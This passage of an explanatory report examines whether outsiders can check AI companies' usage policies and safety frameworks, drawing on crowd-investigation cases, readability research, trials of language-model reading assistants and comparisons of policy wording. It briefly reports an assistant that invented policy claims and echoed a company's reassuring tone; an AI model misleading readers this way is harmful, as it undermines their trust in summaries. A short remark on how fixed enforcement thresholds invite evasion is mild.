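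The task was also vaguer than GuttenPlag's. Two people can easily agree that a passage matches its source, but they may disagree about whether a £200 furniture bill is interesting. Someone who knew the expenses rules had to review the flagged pages again, so the crowd saved the reporters less work than you would expect from the number of pages.

### The wrong suspects in Boston

In April 2013, two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon. Users of Reddit, a discussion site, set up a forum to find the bombers in spectators' photographs and began marking men who carried backpacks. Three days after the attack, the *New York Post* ran a front-page photograph of two innocent spectators whose pictures had already circulated online.

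The FBI released images of its two actual suspects that afternoon. Overnight, Reddit and Twitter users named a university student, missing for a month, as a suspect because some of them thought he looked like one of the men. He had no connection with the attack, and his family received many hostile messages. Searchers later found him dead. Reddit's general manager publicly apologised for the "online witch hunts".

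The clues were too common to identify the bombers, even with real photographs and keen volunteers. Suppose 20,000 people stood near the finish line and one in a hundred had a similar bag and seemed to behave oddly. That would give 200 matches, at most two of them bombers, so each match would have at most a 1% chance of being right. More volunteers would have found more of the 200 without improving those odds. The FBI had security-camera footage and a wounded witness's description of a man who had left a bag.

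Repetition then made a weak guess look confirmed, because people who saw the student's name in many posts could not easily tell that the posts had a common origin. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird et al., 2014) found that corrections of false claims about the bombing spread much less on Twitter than the claims themselves. VroniPlag's rule of withholding a name until the evidence was substantial might have prevented much of the harm.

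### The flaw nobody noticed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Anyone could read the code. One of its functions let a computer test its connection to a server by sending a short message, which the server sent back. The sender stated the message's length, and the server did not check it. An attacker could send a single byte, claim that the message was much longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent server memory, which could include passwords.

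The Heartbleed flaw entered general use in March 2012 and remained there until April 2014, when researchers at Google and the security company Codenomicon found it independently. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that the flaw had affected 24% to 55% of the most popular websites that used encryption.

People have to read code closely for Eric Raymond's saying, often repeated by programmers, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" to hold. Millions of people depended on OpenSSL, but very few read it closely. It had one full-time developer and usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. In the earlier formula for the chance that at least one reader spots a change, *n* is the number of people who read the text. That number can be close to zero for a public document if everyone assumes someone else has checked it.

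Adding reviewers probably helps, but each one misses a lot. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers did not reliably do better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so anyone pooling the reports would need time to discard the mistakes.

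### Crowds under controlled conditions

Fact-checking experiments measure crowd accuracy more systematically than famous cases can, though they test judgements about news, not company policies. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online rated articles after seeing only the headline and opening sentence.

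The average rating from a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans matched the professionals' average about as well as the professionals matched one another. That is a modest standard, because the correlation between professionals was only 0.62 (1 would be perfect agreement). Averaging can therefore cancel out many individual errors, though this result doesn't show that the crowd could have done the professionals' research.

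Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got a less favourable result with fresh news in *Moderating with the Mob*. They collected 12,883 ratings of 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication, when readers could find little previous fact-checking. The crowd did worse than professional fact-checkers, even when the researchers combined its ratings with machine learning. It did best when they counted only the ratings of people with high political knowledge.

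The studies used different articles and different measures of success, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of time. Still, together they give little support for asking a general audience to vote on whether a company has broken a complicated commitment. In both studies, people who knew more about politics agreed with the professionals more often, and knowledge is likely to matter at least as much when people judge a policy dispute.

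### What the successes had in common

Five conditions account for much of the difference between these cases: independent traces, a task that can be split among many people, findings that are easy to check, an editor who controls what is published, and a lasting motive to look.

| Case | Independent traces | Task divides | Findings cheap to verify | Editor | Motive to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
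| MH17 | Many | By image | Mostly | Yes | Strong |
| Xinjiang camps | Several | By location | Partly | Yes | Strong |
| GuttenPlag | 135 source texts | By page | Yes | Core volunteers | Strong |
| MPs' expenses | Few, after redaction | By page | No | Yes | Faded quickly |
| Boston suspects | Few | By photograph | No | Hardly any | Strong |
| Heartbleed | The code itself | By section | Yes, once found | A tiny team | Weak |

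Independent evidence matters because unrelated pieces are less likely to all be wrong. If two unrelated pieces each have a 10% chance of pointing to the wrong place, both will mislead only 1% of the time, but if the second is a copy of the first, the chance stays at 10%. Easy verification also helps, because it lets an organiser accept work from strangers and throw out their mistakes. When checking is difficult, each new volunteer adds to the editor's workload, and an unedited crowd may publish its guesses as findings.

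Whether a task can be divided seems to matter least, since all six tasks divided easily and three still went badly or yielded little. Motive can hurt as well as help. Without it nobody read OpenSSL closely, but in the Boston case it led people to name a suspect before they had good evidence.

Six cases can suggest these conditions but can't confirm them, and famous successes are a selected sample. GuttenPlag won a national prize and brought down a minister, whereas a crowd that finds nothing usually breaks up without anyone writing about it. VroniPlag lists 26 published cases, but calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many theses volunteers checked and how many plagiarised ones they missed. Failures like Heartbleed are even harder to count, because they go unnoticed until somebody finds the flaw.

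Comparing two versions of an AI company's usage policy meets most of the conditions, as does checking whether a system card reports the tests promised in the company's safety framework. Readers can divide the documents by clause, and anyone can check a claimed mismatch against the published text. The main danger is that few people have a reason to read the documents closely, which is also why Heartbleed went undiscovered. Checking whether a company enforces its usage policy is harder because the records that would settle the question are not public, just as the details needed to find flipped homes were redacted from the expenses.

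## Can people read the policies?

Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published rules only if they can find those rules, read them and agree on what they mean. Researchers have measured this mostly for privacy policies, which describe what a company does with personal data, and for terms of service, the contracts that users accept before using a product. Usage policies are often part of those terms, so the findings apply fairly directly to them, but much less to safety frameworks, which companies do not ask users to accept.

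### What a readability score measures

The usual yardstick is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, a readability score that estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs. It is one of four common measures listed in *A BERT-based Empirical Study of Privacy Policies' Compliance with GDPR* (2024):

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Suppose a policy averages 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word. Its grade level is then (0.39 × 25) + (11.8 × 1.8) − 15.59 = 15.4. American high school ends at grade 12, so a reader would need about three years of university to understand this policy.

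The grade depends only on sentence length and word length, so a writer can lower it without making a text any clearer. Cutting every sentence in that policy in half would lower its grade to 10.5, even if readers then had to rejoin the halves to follow the rule. Shuffling the words within each sentence would leave the grade unchanged. The sentence "We may act if we see fit" scores −1.1, below the first year of school, though nobody could say what it commits a company to.

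Lawmakers still rely on such scores. Florida requires insurance policies to score at least 45 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which uses the same two inputs but gives easier texts higher scores. *An Automated Approach to Auditing Disclosure of Third-Party Data Collection* (2018) reports an average score of 35.48 for the privacy policies of 25 prominent data collectors, which is below Florida's minimum for insurance policies.

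Linguists have better tools than readability formulas, and the results can disagree. Samples, Ireland and Kraczon (2024), in *TL;DR*, analysed the documents of 75 social platforms. Terms of use and privacy policies had almost identical median reading-ease scores, 32.6 and 32.2. But on an index of how densely verbs are packed into sentences, terms scored 86.3 and privacy policies 68.1, and terms also had many more phrases nested inside other phrases. When the researchers read the documents themselves, they had found the terms harder, a difference the reading-ease scores did not reflect.

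A half-grade difference between two companies' policies therefore means little. Large gaps are more informative, such as the one between the platforms' terms, which averaged grade 15.8, and Jane Austen's novels, at about grade nine.

### How hard are the AI companies' documents?

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. It compares 74 versions of nine AI companies' privacy policies, the earliest from 2021, with older figures for websites and ordinary software.

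| | AI companies' privacy policies | General software |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 3,346 words (all versions) | 2,178 words (2019) |
| Median Flesch-Kincaid grade | 15.74 (2025) | 13.2 (2019) |
| Sentences with at least one vague word | 75% (2025) | 72% (2021) |

These policies are hard to read, but it is less clear that AI companies write worse ones than other companies do. Policies on more popular websites already averaged about 3,200 words in 2018, and the AI companies' policies are only about 5% longer. The gap in reading grade also spans six years, during which other companies' documents may have become harder to read too. For terms of use, Samples and colleagues compare their median grade of 15.8 with medians of 11 and 14.9 from studies published in 2014 and 2019, though each study used a different sample.

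The vagueness figure needs similar care because long sentences are more likely to count as vague. Tao and colleagues counted a sentence as vague if it contained any word from a fixed list, such as "might" or "sometimes", even if the rest of it was exact. By this measure, the share of vague sentences in the AI companies' policies fell from 81% in 2023 to 75% in 2025. The researchers suggest that companies may be reducing vagueness by adding technical detail that makes the text harder to read.

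A policy's length is also hard to measure when it refers readers to other documents. Anthropic's privacy policy came with 27 supplementary documents, 24 of them help articles.

Tao and colleagues excluded usage policies, and no published study appears to score the readability of AI companies' usage policies. The most similar documents that researchers have measured are social platforms' community guidelines, which set out what users may post. The 47 sets described in *Social Platforms and Their User Terms* (Samples and Ireland, 2023) average about 2,400 words, roughly a third of the length of the platforms' terms. Wikirate's public dataset, *Open Terms Archive Decoding Digital Policies*, scores community guidelines from a range of digital services. According to Wikirate's *Community Guidelines Grade Level*, it averages all the versions that a service published in a year, which could hide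 one unusually difficult revision.

Without readability scores, the best evidence on usage policies comes from people who have read them. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares five AI companies' usage rules as they stood in November 2025, sorting them into 15 categories such as weapons, fraud and child safety. Anthropic's rules covered all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's eight and xAI's seven. A company can make its policy shorter and easier to read by leaving rules out, so the policy that forbids least could get a good readability score.

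Readability scores can also make a rule seem harder to understand than it is. One of OpenAI's rules bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from their personal traits or from profiling. The original wording, scored on its own, is at about grade 14, but most adults could probably say what it forbids.

### Trained readers miss things too

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when prepared readers look for specific facts in the consumer terms of six AI services, 21 documents in all. According to the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group that led the study, these included the usage policy where a company made it part of the contract, as Anthropic does.

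Four readers worked in pairs, with a different pair for each of the six services. The two readers in each pair separately answered 59 questions, such as whether the company trains its models on users' conversations and who is liable for what the model produces. They had practised on other documents, and each question came with likely answers and examples of relevant wording. They were told to report what the text stated without interpreting it.

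Even so, the paired readers often differed. In 57 cases one reader reported something the other had not, and in 29 cases the two gave conflicting answers. One of the four, who had experience with legal terms, then reviewed the documents again with each pair and settled every case.

| Service | Documents | One-sided answers | Conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| ChatGPT | 7 | 5 | 3 |
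| Copilot | 5 | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 15 | 8 |
| Gemini | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Le Chat | 1 | 2 | 0 |

(The figures for each service add up to 58 and 28, one off the published totals in each column, but both sets sum to 86.)

The readers answered 59 questions about each of six services and differed on about a quarter of the 354 answers. The rate is slightly higher without the few questions that only recorded details such as the date.

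In two-thirds of the mismatches, one reader had either overlooked a passage or reported an irrelevant one. A second reader is good protection against these errors, although both are likely to miss a clause buried in an odd place.

The adjudicator's success in settling these disagreements by rereading suggests that most of them came from reading mistakes rather than ambiguous wording. But agreement among four colleagues is weak evidence that they were right, and a company's lawyers might read the same clause differently.

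A different pair read each service, and some pairs may have been more careful than others, so the results in the table can't show that DeepSeek and Copilot have the most confusing terms. The number of documents doesn't explain the differences between services, since ChatGPT had the most documents and the second-fewest mismatches.

The difficulty also depends on the task. When two members of Tao's team sorted thousands of privacy policy changes by topic, they agreed on 93% of them. Deciding whether a new sentence concerns data retention is much easier than searching several documents for everything a company says about liability.

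The right documents were hard to find. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use* website, the link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page on every device the researchers tried. Gemini's terms pointed to a list of additional terms for particular services, but the list's entry for Gemini led back to the page where the researchers had started. Davidson and colleagues had similar trouble with Google. They found a general policy for generative AI but no separate one for Gemini.

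### Who reads at all?

Ordinary users have little reason to read these policies. McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* that an American internet user would need roughly 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. That is about five weeks of full-time work, and the estimate excludes terms of service and usage policies.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and those who opened it typically spent around a minute on a text that would take about half an hour to read. The terms said that NameDrop could pass users' data to their employers and would take their first-born child as payment. About 98% of the students missed these clauses. Students in a study may be less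 careful than people signing up for a service they intend to use, but that probably doesn't explain why so many missed them.

Legal expertise doesn't seem to make people much more likely to read contracts. In a survey of consumer law teachers, cited by Samples and colleagues, none said they always read contracts or disclosures, and 57% said they rarely or never read contracts.

Some economists and lawyers have argued that this does not matter, because an *informed minority* protects everyone else. A seller usually can't tell which customers have read the contract. If enough customers read it and walk away from bad terms, the seller will do better by offering good terms to everybody.

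Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, checked whether such a minority exists. They followed the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those stayed too briefly to read more than a small part of it. Suppose a company has 100,000 shoppers and 200 of them open the agreement. If all 200 dislike it and leave, the company loses 0.2% of its potential sales, which gives it little reason to rewrite the contract.

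Shoppers can learn about terms without opening them, for example from a review or a news story, and browsing records would not show this. Such secondhand reports matter for public scrutiny because they are how most people would hear about a company's broken promise.

### Are a few expert readers enough?

An informed minority of shoppers has to be fairly large to influence a company because each member affects it only through one purchase. A monitor who finds a troubling clause can publish it, and thousands of people can then react without reading the policy. Expert scrutiny cannot replace a user's consent, however, because a user who has not understood the terms has not knowingly agreed to them.

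The reading burden is also much smaller for a specialist. The 200-hour estimate assumes one person reading the policies of every site they use. All 74 versions in Tao's collection come to about 248,000 words, which a person reading 250 words a minute could finish in under 17 hours. One employee of a monitoring organisation could read every version of nine companies' privacy policies in about two working days. Studying them closely would take longer, but it would still be little work compared with testing a model or investigating a company from outside.

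A few readers can be enough for scrutiny if they actually read the policies and someone checks their work. Heartbleed went unnoticed in public code because people weren't actually reading it. Readers' work needs checking because they can disagree, as Pandit's did on a quarter of the answers. A monitor can make its claims easy to check by quoting the clause and linking to an archived copy, so that anyone who doubts a claim can read a few lines instead of 21 documents.

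A small group may still look for the wrong things. In *TermSight*, Huang, August and Sundaram (2026) asked 20 people what they wanted to know from a popular website's terms. All of them wanted to know what power the company had over them, but only eleven mentioned data collection, eight intellectual property, seven purchases and returns, and two content moderation. Davidson and colleagues noticed restrictions on security and psychology research because they were researchers. A few readers from different professions would probably catch more than the same number of privacy lawyers.

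### Labels and volunteer summaries

Reading aids could help more people read policies competently, or help experts work faster. The oldest idea is to replace prose with a standard table, like the nutrition label on food. Kelley, Cesca and colleagues (2010), in *Standardizing Privacy Notices*, compared such tables with ordinary privacy policies in an online study of 764 people. Those who used the standardised formats found information faster and more accurately. This is one of the clearer successes in the field, probably because readers who have learned where to look on one label can find the same fact on the next.

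But a label is useful only if it is true, and companies usually fill in their own. Since December 2020, Apple has required apps in its App Store to carry privacy labels based on what developers declare. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared these labels with how the apps behaved. Among apps labelled as collecting no data, about four in five contained code from a tracking company, and about two in three contacted a known tracking service when first opened. Contacting a tracker does not prove that an app collected data as Apple defines it, but it makes many of the labels hard to believe. *APPSI-139* (2026), a paper presenting a collection of simplified privacy policies, also describes getting companies to follow such standards as a significant challenge.

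Even an inaccurate label can help outsiders. "Data not collected" is a short, definite claim, and the researchers could test it by recording what the app sent over the internet. A usage policy label stating how many accounts a company had suspended for fraud would be just as easy to read, but outsiders couldn't check the number by recording internet traffic.

Volunteers can write summaries without the company's help. On ToS;DR, short for "Terms of Service; Didn't Read", they break terms into short statements, link each one to its source and grade the service overall. One volunteer's entry, *The terms for this service are easy to read* (EarldridgeJazzedPineda, 2023), gives four reasons for praising the terms of the wiki host Miraheze, including the lack of legal jargon. A second volunteer approved the entry about 14 hours later, and the site publicly records both steps. This two-person check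 is a lighter version of the double reading that Pandit's team used.

Short statements of this kind feel clear to most people. In *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025), more than 72% of the understandability ratings for such statements were 7 or higher, and "The service has a no refund policy" averaged 9.67. But people were rating their own understanding, and other experiments show how far such ratings can differ from what people have learned.

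### Assistants built on language models

Language models can explain any policy on request, so readers don't have to wait for volunteers to do it. In *How Smart Are Smart Readers?*, Arbel asks whether such "smart readers" could solve the problem that consumers don't read their contracts. Tao and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have added AI features that help users search their policies or ask questions about them. Anthropic says in *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* that Claude helped simplify some of the company's consumer terms.

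Huang and colleagues built one of these assistants, TermSight, and tested what people learned from it. It puts a one-sentence summary beside each passage of the contract, colours the summary to show whether the passage favours the company or the user, and explains difficult phrases. Twenty people each read two sets of terms for ten minutes, one with TermSight and one in a plain document viewer, and then answered six multiple-choice questions on each.

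Nineteen of the 20 participants preferred TermSight, and the group found reading far easier with it. But they averaged 2.00 correct answers with it and 2.15 without it, so there was no sign that they understood more. When asked to write down what they remembered, they averaged 1.54 correct facts with TermSight and 1.30 without it, a difference too small to be reliable in a group of 20.

The quiz was hard because each contract comprised more than ten policies and the questions required the original wording. Huang and colleagues included it mainly to check that the summaries did no harm, and they note that earlier reading aids also often failed to raise comprehension scores. Still, a tool that makes people feel much better informed without teaching them more could make them overconfident.

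Other studies have measured only whether people feel they understand a policy. For *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026) gave 22 people PRISMe, a browser extension that rates a website's privacy policy and answers questions about it. All of them said the extension's simpler language helped them understand, but the researchers did not test whether it had.

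*You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025), an earlier report on the experiment, found problems in 60 of the assistant's 368 replies, or 16%. Only five replies contained invented information, such as a claim that PayPal's anonymisation of data undergoes external audits, which its policy did not say. Another 12 repeated the company's reassuring tone. One, for example, said that TikTok's data sharing takes place mainly "within TikTok and with trusted partners". That could mislead someone investigating the company more than an obvious mistake would, because it sounds like a neutral summary.

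The researchers then changed the system so that it first searched the policy for relevant passages and answered only from those, and they ran 339 of the questions again. It answered 196, and 185 of those answers (94%) were correct and faithful to the policy. None contained invented information. The price was that it declined to answer the other 143 questions:

- 45 asked about something outside the policy.
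- 42 concerned points on which the policy was vague or only implicit.
- 13 failed because the program had downloaded only part of the policy.
- 43 were questions where the search missed the relevant passage or the answer depended on reading the policy as a whole.

PRISMe ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But the program also retrieved the privacy policy from only 67 of Germany's 100 most visited websites, and a model that was better at explaining policies wouldn't have fixed that.

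People may also consent to a policy without understanding it, even when they have help. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), 293 parents read the privacy policy of a children's learning app in one of six designs, some with highlighting or plain-language explanations, and then took a quiz. In three designs, parents who scored below 80% had to review the policy and try again. In the other three, they could continue without doing so, and 97.3% of those who scored below 80% gave their consent.

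Expert readers have better prospects because they can use an assistant to find passages and then read the originals. They need to be most careful when it finds nothing. In one case, PRISMe's revised version could not identify how a company protected its data, although the policy mentioned firewalls, encryption and access controls. A monitor who relied on that reply might have accused the company of making no promise to protect data.

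## Are the rules precise enough to check?

A rule can be easy to understand but too vague to check. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, now publishes its documents under the name SpaceXSI. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) allows customers to use the service "so long as you use it to be a good human". Two people with a full record of a customer's requests could still disagree about whether that customer had been a good human.

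Simplifying a policy can make it harder to audit. Google's December 2024 announcement, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, introduced simpler language and exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses. Outsiders can't always tell a permitted use from a violation, which is also a problem with Anthropic's exceptions for security professionals.

### The parts of a checkable rule

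A rule is checkable if two outsiders with the same evidence would agree whether it was kept. That usually takes five parts:

1. Who must act.
2. What triggers the duty.
3. What that person or company must do.
4. By when.
5. What evidence would show it.

SB 53's rule on changes to safety frameworks has all five parts. A large developer (who) that materially changes its framework (trigger) must publish the new version and a justification (action) within 30 days (deadline), and anyone can look for them on the company's website (evidence). Lawyers could argue about what counts as a material change, but they would probably agree on most cases.

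A duty to do something needs a deadline. If a company promises to review reports of abuse without setting one, outsiders can never show that it is late. A plain ban, such as one on writing phishing emails, needs no deadline because it always applies.

Even exact wording doesn't make a rule checkable if only the company and its customer can see the records.

### What usage policies ban

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) sorted the usage policies of 30 AI developers, as of April 2024, line by line into 127 distinct banned uses. Twenty-six developers explicitly banned misinformation, and 26 banned harassment. Fewer named harm to children (21), political content (9), medical advice (8), weapons (7) or surveillance (7). All 30 banned illegal content, so the developers that did not name child abuse still did not permit it.

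Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the 127 uses, OpenAI's 46, and the policy of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute only six. These counts measure detail more than strictness. Fraud and scams count as two uses, for example, so a company that names both scores higher than one that broadly bans deception, even though the broad ban may forbid more.

Klyman also calculated how often two developers matched, either because both banned a use or because neither mentioned it. Counting shared omissions as matches makes short policies look alike. Two developers that each banned ten uses, with none in common, would still match on 107 of the 127 uses, or 84%.

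Developers disclosed much less about enforcement. Of the 14 developers whose transparency reports Klyman cites, ten gave some general details, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they gave users a reason for enforcement actions. Google reported that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Outsiders couldn't tell whether nobody had broken the rules, Google hadn't looked for violations, or it had acted under a different policy.

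The current policies of four large developers still vary widely in detail. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has 15 groups of universal bans, further requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for cases such as chatbots and products for children. Its latest revision took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* in the policy archive ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, has five groups of mostly one-line rules. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has four headings and 20 short entries.

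The companies' rules on weapons differ widely in substance. Anthropic bans designing or producing weapons and spells out the ban in detail, including targeting software and the enrichment of nuclear material. OpenAI bans developing, buying or using weapons, including conventional ones, in a single line. SpaceXSI names only biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction. Google has no separate weapons ban, only general ones on violence and illegal activity. Someone who used AI to design a lawful hunting rifle would break Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, but probably not Google's or SpaceXSI's.

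Companies also allow exceptions without committing to publish them. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI may grant "case-by-case exceptions" to specific partners.

### One rule in four versions

All four companies restrict the use of AI for important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or insure, but their definitions of the restricted uses differ in nearly every part.

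| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The user, through a reviewer with relevant training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one | The user, through any human reviewer | The user, through any human supervisor | The user |
| Trigger | A recommendation in one of 11 defined areas | Automating a "high-stakes" action in areas "such as" 12 listed ones | An automated decision with a "material detrimental impact" on rights; seven example areas | An automated decision affecting safety, rights or well-being; seven example areas |
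| Action | Review the recommendation "meaningfully", with power to change it, and tell the affected person that AI was used | Human review | Human supervision | Apparently, make no such decisions |
| Deadline | Review before giving the advice or carrying out the decision; none for telling the person | None stated | None stated | Not needed for a ban |
| Evidence outsiders could see | The notice to the affected person | None specified | None specified | None specified |

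Suppose an employer has a model rank 200 job applicants, and a manager glances at the list before rejecting 190 of them. Anthropic lists ranking candidates as a high-risk use, so its rule applies, but people could still dispute whether the manager was qualified and whether a glance is a meaningful review. The glance might satisfy OpenAI's rule, and it is unclear whether that rule requires the review to come before the rejections. Google's term, "human supervision," is even less precise.

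SpaceXSI's version of the rule looks the strictest because it has no exception for human review. But the company lists the banned practice among ways of "not complying with laws or regulations", so the rule could cover every automated hiring decision or only the illegal ones. And if the manager glances at the decision, that might mean it wasn't automated.

Anthropic's wording is the closest to checkable, and some of its exclusions are precise. For example, an insurer may pay a claim in full without human review, but paying only part of it requires review. The duty to tell people that AI was used is the only requirement in the table that would produce evidence outside the customer's own records, since a rejected applicant knows whether she received a notice.

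Anthropic does not require the notice to name Claude or Anthropic, which weakens that evidence because an applicant who gets a notice can't tell whose policy applied. An applicant who gets no notice may never suspect that AI was involved. To detect the omission, someone would first have to find out that the employer used Claude.

Small changes in wording can clarify who must follow a rule. In a copy from autumn 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement. It was unclear whether this covered a person asking ChatGPT about their own illness. OpenAI now prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others, which makes it much clearer that the rule applies to people who build products.

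Some statements that look like rules bind nobody. Davidson and colleagues cite OpenAI's service terms, which describe its services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking its chatbot about health and wellness. Neither the company nor its users broke a rule, because a statement of intention doesn't require anyone to do anything.

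### What the companies promise to do

The table covers only what customers must do, and companies are much vaguer about what they themselves will do. When Anthropic suspects a violation, it "may warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. "May" allows it to do nothing, so no response could break this rule. SpaceXSI warns that violations "could result in action". The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for misuse, but gives no target for how much of it they should find.

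OpenAI tells users that they can appeal enforcement mistakes and that it "will work to make things right". A suspended user can test whether the appeal route exists, but there is no deadline for an answer.

The firmest promises concern child sexual abuse material. Anthropic promises to report what it detects to the relevant authorities, while OpenAI and SpaceXSI promise to report to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. These promises specify who must act, when, and what they must do. The reports also create a record outside the company, so someone else could confirm that they arrived, but not how many cases the company missed.

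### How specific are the safety frameworks?

Companies' safety frameworks are often vague too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them, and each of these four areas had equal weight. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention it and 100% if it met the highest standard.

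| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | NVIDIA | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18%. The team assessed only the documents, comparing them with a deliberately demanding ideal, so the scores don't measure how many promises companies kept, and a careful company that published little would score badly. The scores involve judgement, though the team published its reasoning for all 780 so that others could check it. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third, which is a reason to read that score with some care. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the team scored.

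The results on measurable thresholds are the most relevant to whether outsiders can check the rules. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for setting numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A typical framework refers to "meaningful uplift" (significant extra help to an attacker) without defining how much help counts as meaningful.

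Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most important decisions, including whether to pause development. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". This leaves xAI to decide both whether risks have reached that level and whether to act. The team gave such wording lower marks than firm commitments. Google DeepMind lost marks when it changed its statement that its safety case "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

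Some triggers depend on what competitors do. Under Meta's framework, a model crosses the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so to check this, an outsider would also need to know what every rival model could do. If one company lowers its standards, such comparisons can weaken the requirements on the others.

Better wording is possible. Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any company had achieved on each criterion and combined them into an imaginary framework, which scored 54%, three times the median. Every part of it came from a promise that some company had already published, though this doesn't prove that one company could carry out all of them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers. The researchers suggest that companies outside that group may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face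 less pressure to implement them.

### Clear wording that gives the company all the power

A document can also be clear but give the company so much discretion that the company can hardly ever break it. For example, in its *Terms of Service*, xAI reserves the right to suspend the service for any reason or "no reason where permitted by applicable law".

The Platform Asymmetry Index, a student-led project published by Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab in June 2026, tries to measure this separately from readability. It covers online platforms' terms of service and privacy policies, not AI companies' usage policies. Its Style Index measures how a company addresses users, such as whether it writes "we may" or "users must". Its Power Index compares users' burdens with their protections and measures how much the company can decide alone.

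Platforms' rankings on privacy policies barely correlated with their rankings on terms of service. If the same holds for AI companies, a balanced privacy policy is no evidence of a balanced usage policy. The project also found no clear improvement after 2018, when the EU's data protection law began to require plain language. Documents were slightly more one-sided afterward, but the difference was not statistically significant.

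These results are preliminary. Changing the vocabulary the program searched for made little difference to the rankings, but changing the number of dimensions in the index did. Legal experts were also still checking the automated classifications. The index may help monitors decide which documents to read first, but it doesn't measure whether a particular promise can be checked, since a company could give up a lot of power in terms too vague to enforce.

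### When is vagueness justified?

Companies have good reasons to keep some discretion. In safety frameworks, the strongest is technical uncertainty, because companies are setting thresholds for abilities that no model has yet shown. A precise threshold in the wrong place could lead staff to ignore a real danger or waste effort on a false one. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible frameworks may suit companies still learning how to manage these risks, even though these frameworks are poor tools for public accountability.

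A company that is unsure where to set a threshold can still be specific about who applies it and how often the company tests its models. The South Korean company Naver committed to testing every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, and Anthropic got full marks for its testing schedule. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this criterion. All twelve face much the same technical uncertainty, so it probably doesn't explain the difference in scores.

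Companies can also revise a precise promise when they learn more. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development and published a long explanation. Critics could object because the old commitment was specific enough for them to see what Anthropic had removed.

For usage policies, the better argument for discretion is that precise rules can help people evade them. If a company promised to suspend any account after three flagged requests for phishing emails, a fraudster would open a new account after two. This is a good reason to keep detection methods secret but a much weaker reason to withhold results, because a fraudster learns little from the number of accounts a company suspended last year.

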